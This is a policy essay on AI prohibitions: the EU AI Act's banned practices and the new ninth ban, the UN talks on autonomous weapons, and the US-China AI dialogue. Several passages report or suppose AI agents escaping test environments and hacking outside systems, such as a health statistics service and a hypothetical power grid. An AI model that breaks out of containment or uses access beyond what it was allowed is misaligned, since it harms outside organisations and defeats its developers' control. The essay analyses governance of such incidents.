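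The argument for the exceptions is that searching recorded footage may come too late to rescue an abducted child or prevent an attack. The governments that wanted the exceptions could also argue that an absolute ban was not a realistic option, and that requiring a judge's approval for each search is better than having no specific EU rule. Any member state can adopt stricter rules, and if it passes no law authorising the exceptions, its police cannot use them.

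Both sides are partly right, but this ban is not a red line if a red line must hold whatever the benefit. Police can get an exception when the benefit is large enough and a judge agrees, much as they would get a search warrant. How well the ban protects people will depend on how often police apply and how often judges refuse. National authorities must report on these uses to the Commission every year, so the evidence should eventually be available.

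### The ninth ban

The omnibus is mainly meant to make the AI Act easier for businesses to follow, but it kept all eight existing bans and added one that the Commission had not proposed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the new ban to the Council, which represents national governments and included it in its March 2026 negotiating position, while the Parliament added an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content.

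Under the European Union's text, a provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material. A provider also breaks it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse. A person or organisation using the system breaks the ban only if they use it in order to make such material.

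This is the closest Article 5 comes to a capability ban. According to the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, providers may still develop the technical capability. They may also release it if they add safeguards such as cleaned training data, trained refusals and output filters. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The standard proposed in the civil-society essay on the OECD site is much stricter, requiring a system to refuse every forbidden request even when a user tries to trick it. Europe's legislators chose a standard that a careful company can meet today and that tightens as safeguards improve, but regulators and courts will have to argue about what "sufficiently" means.

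Testing whether a model crosses a red line can involve committing the banned act. For example, an evaluator who checks whether a model produces child abuse images may produce some in the process. The recitals therefore allow such testing where national law recognises a defence for it. A red line on biological weapons or self-replication would need a similar exemption.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no fine or order under Article 5 appears to be widely known, though a minor national decision could easily have escaped notice. In October, twenty months after the first bans applied, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as the rules' first enforcement test. The investigation concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations, which is not one of the banned practices, and it is unclear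 whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Article 5 prohibits selling, deploying or using certain systems, and a developer whose model escapes during testing may have done none of these.

The lack of known penalties is weak evidence of whether the bans work. Companies may have quietly withdrawn products, which would count as success. But enforcement started slowly. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are dated two days after the first bans took effect, and the Act's provisions on fines applied only from August 2025. The ninth ban is only days old.

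### Do the bans spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU because of the size of its market. Companies may follow the strictest major market's rules everywhere because offering one version of a product is cheaper than offering two. Foreign legislators may then copy the rules, sometimes because their own exporters already comply. The first step is easy to see with the AI Act, which applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

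The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, spread partly because companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply and had little reason to maintain a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the EU's risk assessments and disclosures only for European customers. They also cite Iradukunda's reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code will carry them into every market.

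Most of Article 5 looks closer to Christoph's case. A vendor can stop selling emotion recognition to European employers and keep selling it to American ones. The ban on live face recognition restricts police in Europe but gives police elsewhere no commercial reason to limit their use of it. The ninth ban is the most likely exception, because refusals trained into an image model apply wherever the model is used, although a company could still turn on its output filters only in Europe.

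The mapping by Schwab and colleagues partly tests whether legislators follow. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and recorded each relevant provision separately. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. The study counts only rules connected to general-purpose AI, so it could miss a foreign ban on social scoring, for example, if the ban is part of a general AI law. Its framework also draws partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete than they otherwise might.

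Within that sample, the bills closest to the EU's approach have stalled. An expert on Chile told the researchers that the government's revised bill was closely modelled on the AI Act, and that universities, companies and civil society had opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not backed it. Brazil's general AI bill has been in the legislature for more than three years, although the country's criminal, judicial and electoral law already includes binding rules on AI. Kenya's bill is still in committee. Nigeria drafted a comprehensive bill with duties to assess and evaluate AI, but the study found no prohibitions in it.

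Other governments have declined to legislate this way. A Canadian expert expected no general AI law because the government's priority was commercialisation. Japan relies on guidance, and Britain's binding rules are in its laws on online safety and crime. Switzerland has hardly any rules of its own, which reviewers attributed to its reliance on the AI Act's reach abroad. This is a limited form of the Brussels effect, but Swiss residents still have no ban under Swiss law that they can invoke.

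South Korea came closest to the EU's approach, and is the only other jurisdiction in the sample with binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. It mainly adopted restrictions rather than bans, and its duties differ from the EU's. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two further conditions. A model trained with an amount of compute between the two thresholds therefore faces the stricter duties in Europe but not in Korea.

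The wider pattern of prohibitions is also a poor basis for an agreement on dangerous capabilities. Capability bans are much rarer than use bans and less often binding. Two fifths of them specify a way to detect breaches, compared with about half of the use bans. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India have 19 of the 24 capability bans, mostly in guidance and ethics documents. By the study's percentages, only about eight of the 127 prohibitions name a monitor other than the party they regulate. No AI safety institute has a duty to watch for breaches, and neither does the EU's AI Office, although it can punish some of them.

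The United States has also put pressure on the EU over its technology rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American companies. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that repeated delays have already weakened the AI Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for some systems and a year for others. The official reasons are late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and costs to business, and it is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed. Negotiators left the bans intact, perhaps because few large companies depend on the banned practices.

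## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that serves only military purposes. States have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons since 2013, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This is the longest-running attempt at an international AI prohibition. So far the talks have produced no prohibition, only a list of principles, a set of draft elements and, on 21 November 2026, a mandate to write a text that may or may not be legally binding.

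### The convention and its expert group

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework convention on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, each covering one category of weapon. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers encourages campaigners because it banned a weapon before armies had deployed it. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

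The convention's 128 parties decide everything by consensus, down to the agenda and single words in a report. In return, the forum includes states that a ban would most need to cover, among them the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

The parties first held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. Despite its name, the group consists largely of diplomats and is open to every party. It works by consensus and can only make recommendations, so any party can block a proposal in the group and again when the parties decide whether to adopt it.

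In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are soft law. They affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they do not rule out any weapon. Many states saw the principles as a first step towards limits. However, principle (h) asks states to consider how the technology could help armies comply with the law, which gave opponents of limits an argument. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the group, cited that principle to argue that states should look for humanitarian benefits as well as risks.

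The next review conference, in December 2021, failed to start negotiations. Fortune (2021) named the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents of binding restrictions. The parties gave the group ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, wording that Human Rights Watch (2021) called vague. The American representative described this as "a dream mandate" for all countries because it did not rule out any outcome.

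A stronger mandate in 2023 gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a "rolling text" of those elements. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, after a session that ran past midnight. Human Rights Watch (2026) described the report as significantly watered down, though the report left the parties free to open negotiations in November.

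### Two prohibitions and a set of restrictions

The best-known treaty proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has promoted it since 2021. Many states now support something similar. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. All other autonomous weapons would stay legal, but with limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Users would also have to keep these weapons away from civilians, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

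The prohibition on targeting people has a moral basis and a legal one. Supporters think it is wrong to let a sensor reading determine whether someone is killed. The law of war also protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and a machine would have to recognise them reliably during a battle.

Opponents reply that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Russia argued in November that existing law already governs these technologies, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Another argument is that better sensors could spare civilians whom a tired or frightened soldier would have hit. That may be true of some weapons, but it is a better argument for regulating autonomy than for leaving the rules as they are. Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric had answered the legal point in a 2023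 joint appeal, arguing that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply to these weapons (UN News, 2023).

### One drone, several definitions

UN guidance, as Jurist summarises it, defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. This definition becomes unclear when applied to a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives onto a target.

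If a drone sends video to an operator, who picks out a vehicle and orders the strike, hardly anyone would call the drone an autonomous weapon. But if the software highlights targets and the operator has five seconds to approve each one, the human decision may be little more than a formality. This is why campaigners and the ICRC ask for "meaningful" human control, although that word needs a definition too.

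Now suppose a commander sends the drone to patrol an area for two hours and attack any radar whose signal matches a stored list. Nobody approves the individual strike, so under the UN definition the weapon is autonomous. The commander could object that a human selected enemy radars in that area as the target, and that the drone only found one. Israel's Harpy, designed in the late twentieth century, works roughly like this. A definition that covers the Harpy would restrict a type of weapon that armies have owned for decades, and many of those armies would resist that.

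A third version uses a camera and image recognition to look for armoured vehicles. The human role is the same as with the radar hunter, but the results are harder to predict. In an area with 4 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones, software that recognises 95 percent of the armoured vehicles but mistakes 2 percent of the civilian ones for targets would flag, on average, 3.8 armoured vehicles and 4 civilian ones. Slightly more than half of its matches would therefore be civilian. Over an empty desert, the same drone would make almost no such mistakes. Because the predictability of its effects depends on where it is used as well as on its design, there is good reason to combine a prohibition with limits on where and for how long armies may use such weapons.

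The ICRC's second prohibition would ban a version that looks for people carrying rifles. It would probably not ban the version that looks for armoured vehicles, even though a strike would kill the crew. An inspector might not be able to tell the two apart, because the difference could be a software setting. The option to strike without an operator's approval could also be a software setting, and just as hard to detect. An army under heavy radio jamming, which cuts the link to the operator, would have a strong incentive to turn that option on.

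Governments can also define autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban barely restricts them. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China listed the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that no human intervenes during the whole mission and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A ban on weapons with these features would not cover any of the versions above if an operator could call the drone back. A state could endorse it and still build nearly every autonomous weapon that an army is likely to want.

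### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met again from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow the group's report. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

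Europe was mostly in favour. France, Germany and Italy joined a call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate, but the United Kingdom, which had argued earlier that existing international law was enough, did not. The United States largely wanted to let each state impose its own controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). China's position was less clear. It has discussed military AI directly with the United States, outside the convention.

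Supporters of a treaty cited several counts of states, which measure different things.

| Count | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 42 states | September 2025 | Joint statement, read by Brazil, that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW |
| More than 70 states | September 2026 | Support for using the expert group's elements as a basis for negotiations |
| 50 states | October 2026 | Joint call, led by Ireland, for a strict negotiating mandate |
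| 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | 29 October 2026 | Vote in a General Assembly committee urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |
| 98 states | November 2026 | A campaign's tally, halfway through the conference, of support for a binding instrument |

The 163 states that voted in favour are the largest group of supporters, but their vote is weak evidence of support for a treaty. An "instrument" need not be binding, and a General Assembly vote commits a government to very little. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

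The tally of 98 comes closer to measuring support for a treaty, although it is probably slightly too high. The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes them all as supporters, while Jurist describes the same states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Either way, no majority was large enough to produce a mandate under the consensus rule.

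### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The most detailed account of the week is by Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He relied partly on what delegates told him, because the final negotiations took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia began by blocking the agenda on Monday. A clear majority still backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, its operative parts were all in square brackets, the usual sign that delegations disagree, and some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".

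On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is already a framework convention. The majority then made a series of concessions. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and later the presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

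The final mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. The group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide. A state that dislikes the result can block the text in the group, or accept the text there and later block its adoption as a protocol.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the talks, saw a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view is reasonable compared with 2021, when the group had ten days to look for "possible measures", but the progress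 since 2023 is small. The group has gone from formulating elements of an instrument to elaborating the instrument itself, and the instrument's legal nature is as open as it was then.

### Who blocked the mandate?

Accounts of the conference disagree about who was responsible for its failure. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian, attribute it to Russia. A Swissinfo article excerpted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) instead singles out the United States "among others". Jurist and Løvold both name Russia and the United States, and neither lists China among the countries that blocked the mandate.

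These accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. Russia made the decisive objections on the last night, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The United States had opposed binding rules throughout and had voted three weeks earlier against a resolution calling only for negotiations on "an instrument". Under a consensus rule, once one state has objected, others that share its view can keep quiet. Nobody outside the room can be sure that the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text if Russia had, but its October vote suggests that it might not have.

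Supporters probably could not secure a binding protocol even if Russia changed its policy, because the United States and Israel also oppose one.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Twice, governments that failed to get a ban in the CCW have written one elsewhere, each time in less than a year and a half. In 1996 the CCW parties agreed only to tighten their rules on landmines, so Canada invited willing states to return the next year and sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. The negotiating rules allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed in Ottawa in December 1997. Ten years later, after a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, Norway did much the same for those weapons. More than 100 states adopted that treaty in Dublin in 2008.

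The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined either treaty. Even so, the treaties had some effect on outsiders. The legal trade in antipersonnel mines almost disappeared, and Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016 after demand fell and the weapons became controversial. But Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States sent some to Ukraine.

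Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munition treaty in 2025, and it and four other countries bordering Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Poland) have withdrawn from the landmine treaty. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports new threats of procurement and proliferation of cluster munitions. States seem more likely to keep to these bans when they do not expect to be invaded.

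The case for a separate treaty on autonomous weapons does not depend on stopping Russia. *Code and Conflict* (Minor, 2025) argues that legal rules would reduce risks and better protect civilians even if some states stayed out, and that a broad range of countries could already negotiate them. Without a veto, these countries could agree on precise definitions and keep the word "prohibitions". The treaty would bind its members' armed forces and, if the drafters wished, their arms exporters. It would also give other governments, investors and engineers a standard for judging states that had not joined. The alternative is two more years of talks in a forum where the same states still have a veto.

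Opponents have a strong argument because autonomous weapons differ from landmines. Most major armies could manage without antipersonnel mines, but drones may soon need autonomy to reach their targets at all. A member at war with a non-member would therefore give up much more than it did under the landmine treaty, and the withdrawals from that treaty near Russia suggest that some members would leave. Breaches would also be harder to prove, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person approved the strike, whereas a mine in the ground is itself evidence. Several of the states most able to build autonomous weapons would also remain outside the treaty.

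The states that support negotiations also seem unlikely to follow them outside the CCW. The 163 states asked the CCW to negotiate, and the 42 that endorsed the rolling text in 2025 also specified negotiations there. After the 2021 failure, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, thought an outside process was likely and the only way to make substantive progress. Five years later, no government had opened treaty negotiations outside the CCW. Many supporters may want a treaty mainly if the military powers join it.

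The General Assembly offers a middle course, since it includes the military powers but gives them no veto. In December 2024 it ordered informal talks in New York for the following year (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). It could order treaty negotiations in the same way. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent, since the Assembly adopted it by vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Objectors could still refuse to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they could no longer block its adoption.

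A treaty without the major powers would probably do the most good if it focused on weapons that target people. The moral objection is strongest there, and parties to the landmine treaty have already accepted something close to it, since an antipersonnel mine kills whoever sets it off without any further human decision. Limits on drones that hunt radars or tanks would be much harder to keep in a war against a state outside the treaty. Starting early would also help. According to ABC News, activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in only a few places so far. If supporters wait for the expert group to finish in 2028, they may be asking armies to give up weapons already in general use.

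## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

On 19 November 2026, the fourth day of the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. By the American account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible because a spoken understanding between leaders is not binding.

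A deal between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI development without UN involvement. So far, the two countries have mainly agreed to talk and to warn each other when something goes wrong.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

The two governments recognised the need for formal talks on AI in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The delegations were badly matched, as the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Washington treated the talks as a specialised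 channel for managing AI risk, whereas Beijing saw them largely as a way to steady the whole relationship.

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a fairly precise use ban because it names the decision that AI may not make. But AI may still influence that decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning controls the launch even if software produced the warning and nobody has time to check it. The promise also required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to automate a launch, and it included no way to verify compliance.

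After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue with the United States, but the visit appears to have produced no limit on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the new dialogue, still called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries and said the Geneva channel had not continued after the change of administration in Washington. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the visit had produced few major new deals of any kind. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful and judged that the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

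China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the American side. Including AI in the trade talks makes it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chips, but it also puts a finance minister in charge of a technical subject.

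Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. It also announced a communication channel for incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet and notes that it does not define an incident. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not limit it to systems far beyond human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

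After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said on the same day that he would not allow strong regulations that suppress the technology.

The military pledge became public a day later, when Bessent described it in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target would break the first version of the pledge. The second requires a human only in launching a major operation, so a general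 could approve an offensive and then leave a thousand drones to choose targets for a week.

### Two official accounts

The table compares American and Chinese statements. The Chinese statements come mainly from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and, for Shenzhen, from a headline in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
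| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Human control, as described after Shenzhen | Humans involved in major military decisions | China and the United States should ensure that AI always stays under human control |

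The US and Chinese accounts from September match on almost everything except the term for the technology. The White House said both leaders had chosen "super intelligence", but Chinese statements kept "artificial intelligence". The difference hardly matters for discussion, but a treaty would need a shared definition of the systems it covers.

The November accounts differ more. Xi's phrase covers all AI and does not refer specifically to armies, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the pledge Bessent described. Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, before anyone mentioned a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

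The two sides also described different agendas for the November session. Bessent expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a broader agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted shared risk grades, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, consequences for a side that fails to report, and a voice for more countries. This last request conflicts with the American position, since Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

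It is unclear whether the November session took place, as there seems to be no public report of it. When asked on 8 October about the date and the level of the officials, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred the question to another department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's article still described the session as planned for November. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

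No joint US-Chinese text on AI from 2026 appears to be public. The record consists of a White House fact sheet, Chinese summaries and remarks to journalists. These commitments are soft law at most, and a remark in a television interview is weaker than a declaration signed by both sides. The leaders have another chance to produce a text in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

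### The race as a game

Both governments say they want AI to stay under human control, yet neither has offered to slow down. A simple two-player game shows why. Each country chooses to restrain its AI development or to race, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for that country.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
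| **United States races** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3 points by doing the same and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 points by showing restraint and 1 by racing. The United States therefore gets one point more by racing, whatever China does. The same holds for China, so both race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

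An agreement can change the result if cheating is risky. Suppose the other side detects cheating with probability *p*, and a cheater who is caught loses *f*. If one country restrains itself, the other can expect 4 − *pf* from cheating and 3 from restraint, so restraint is the better choice when *pf* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, detection must be more likely than not to deter cheating. With a penalty of 4, a detection probability just above one in four is enough. If the penalty is below 1, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

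This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it assumes the other side shows restraint. If the other side is racing, restraint still yields 0 and racing still yields 1, assuming nobody collects penalties once both have abandoned the deal. Let *q* be the probability that the other side keeps its word. On average, restraint yields 3*q* and racing yields (4 − *pf*)*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* × *p* × *f* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2 and a 75 percent chance of detection, each government would have to be more than two-thirds confident that the other will comply. Checks therefore have to reassure each side in advance as well as catch cheating afterwards.

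The result depends heavily on the numbers, and disagreements about AI risk are partly disagreements about those numbers. The 4 for racing alone assumes that the winner can control what it builds. In September a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at 10 percent, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If racing alone carried a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −10, it would be worth 0.9 × 4 − 1, or 2.6. A country whose rival holds back would then do better to hold back too, even without any penalty. But if its rival races, it would still do better to race, as long as a second racer added little to the danger, because the disaster would hit both countries anyway. So fear of catastrophe can make a deal easier to keep even when starting one is still hard.

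The payoffs are also the same for both countries, although their positions differ. The United States has the strongest models, and a freeze would preserve its lead, so China might value mutual restraint at only 2. To deter China, *pf* would then have to exceed 2, so a penalty of 2 would not be enough even if detection were certain.

Real governments also play this game more than once. A country that cheats gains one point now but loses two in every later round if the other side responds by racing. The threat of those losses could sustain a deal without formal penalties if each side notices cheating reasonably soon. It would not help if cheating successfully once gave a country a lead that the other could never close. Many people in both capitals fear that advanced AI could create such a lead.

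Companies build the models, and they don't always behave as the game predicts. ABC News reports that Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September and that OpenAI also scaled back its development, with no Chinese promise in return. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A company with a lead can slow down a little, but that is poor evidence that a government would accept falling behind.

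### Can rivals agree on limits?

Many American officials talk as if the AI race with China ruled out any limits on AI. Trump has said "Whoever wins with AI wins". Bessent said before the September talks that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

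This is a good argument against a general slowdown but a weaker one against narrow limits, because a country can promise not to release a model that helps terrorists make a virus and still compete in almost everything else. In the game, a narrow limit reduces what a cheater gains. Bessent himself said that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition. Narrow limits are difficult because the most dangerous abilities often come with the most useful ones. A model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers, so each government would worry that limiting cyberattack agents meant giving up a military advantage.

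Others think limits can work between governments that distrust each other if each can check the other's conduct. The game partly supports this view, since it does not require goodwill once *p* and *f* are high enough. But nobody has tested the view on AI, because neither government has publicly proposed both a limit and a way to check it. The military pledge would be especially hard to check, since a software setting can determine whether a drone requests approval. Limits on training look more promising because training leaves physical traces, though the technical means of checking such limits are still immature. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information but warns that distrust could hinder even those.

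On a more modest view, talks serve mainly to stop an accident from turning into a conflict. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American servers and may reasonably take it for an attack. With a working channel, an American official could call within the hour, explain what the agent is, and say how to shut it out. Christopher LaRoche, writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cites the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example. He argues that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when to call or common understanding of how to respond.

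The call also depends on several earlier steps. The company has to notice the escape and tell its government, which might not otherwise hear about it. Officials then have to decide that it is serious enough to report, even though doing so may embarrass them or reveal what an unreleased model can do. The Chinese side also has to believe them. Because an attacker would also claim it was an accident, the caller would probably have to hand over technical evidence quickly. Public statements have not resolved these questions. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify, and EconoTimes found in November that nobody had said who would staff the channel.

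Anyone drafting a definition could usefully test it on a recent case. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The definition would have to settle whether the United States must tell China about such an event. The harm was small and fell on a third country, which is a reason not to require a report. But the event showed that a leading model could escape a company's control, which is the kind of thing the other government would most want to know.

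The incident channel, though unfinished, is the most valuable thing the two governments have agreed on so far. Both sides lose from a war that starts by mistake, and a government usually has an interest in making a true warning believed, so the channel avoids the dilemma that restraint faces. But it does very little to slow the race, because it carries only what each side chooses to report, which barely raises the chance of detecting a cheat, and there is no penalty for staying silent. Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who wrote the Caixin article, notes that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

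### Chips as a bargaining tool

American export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy with a licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.

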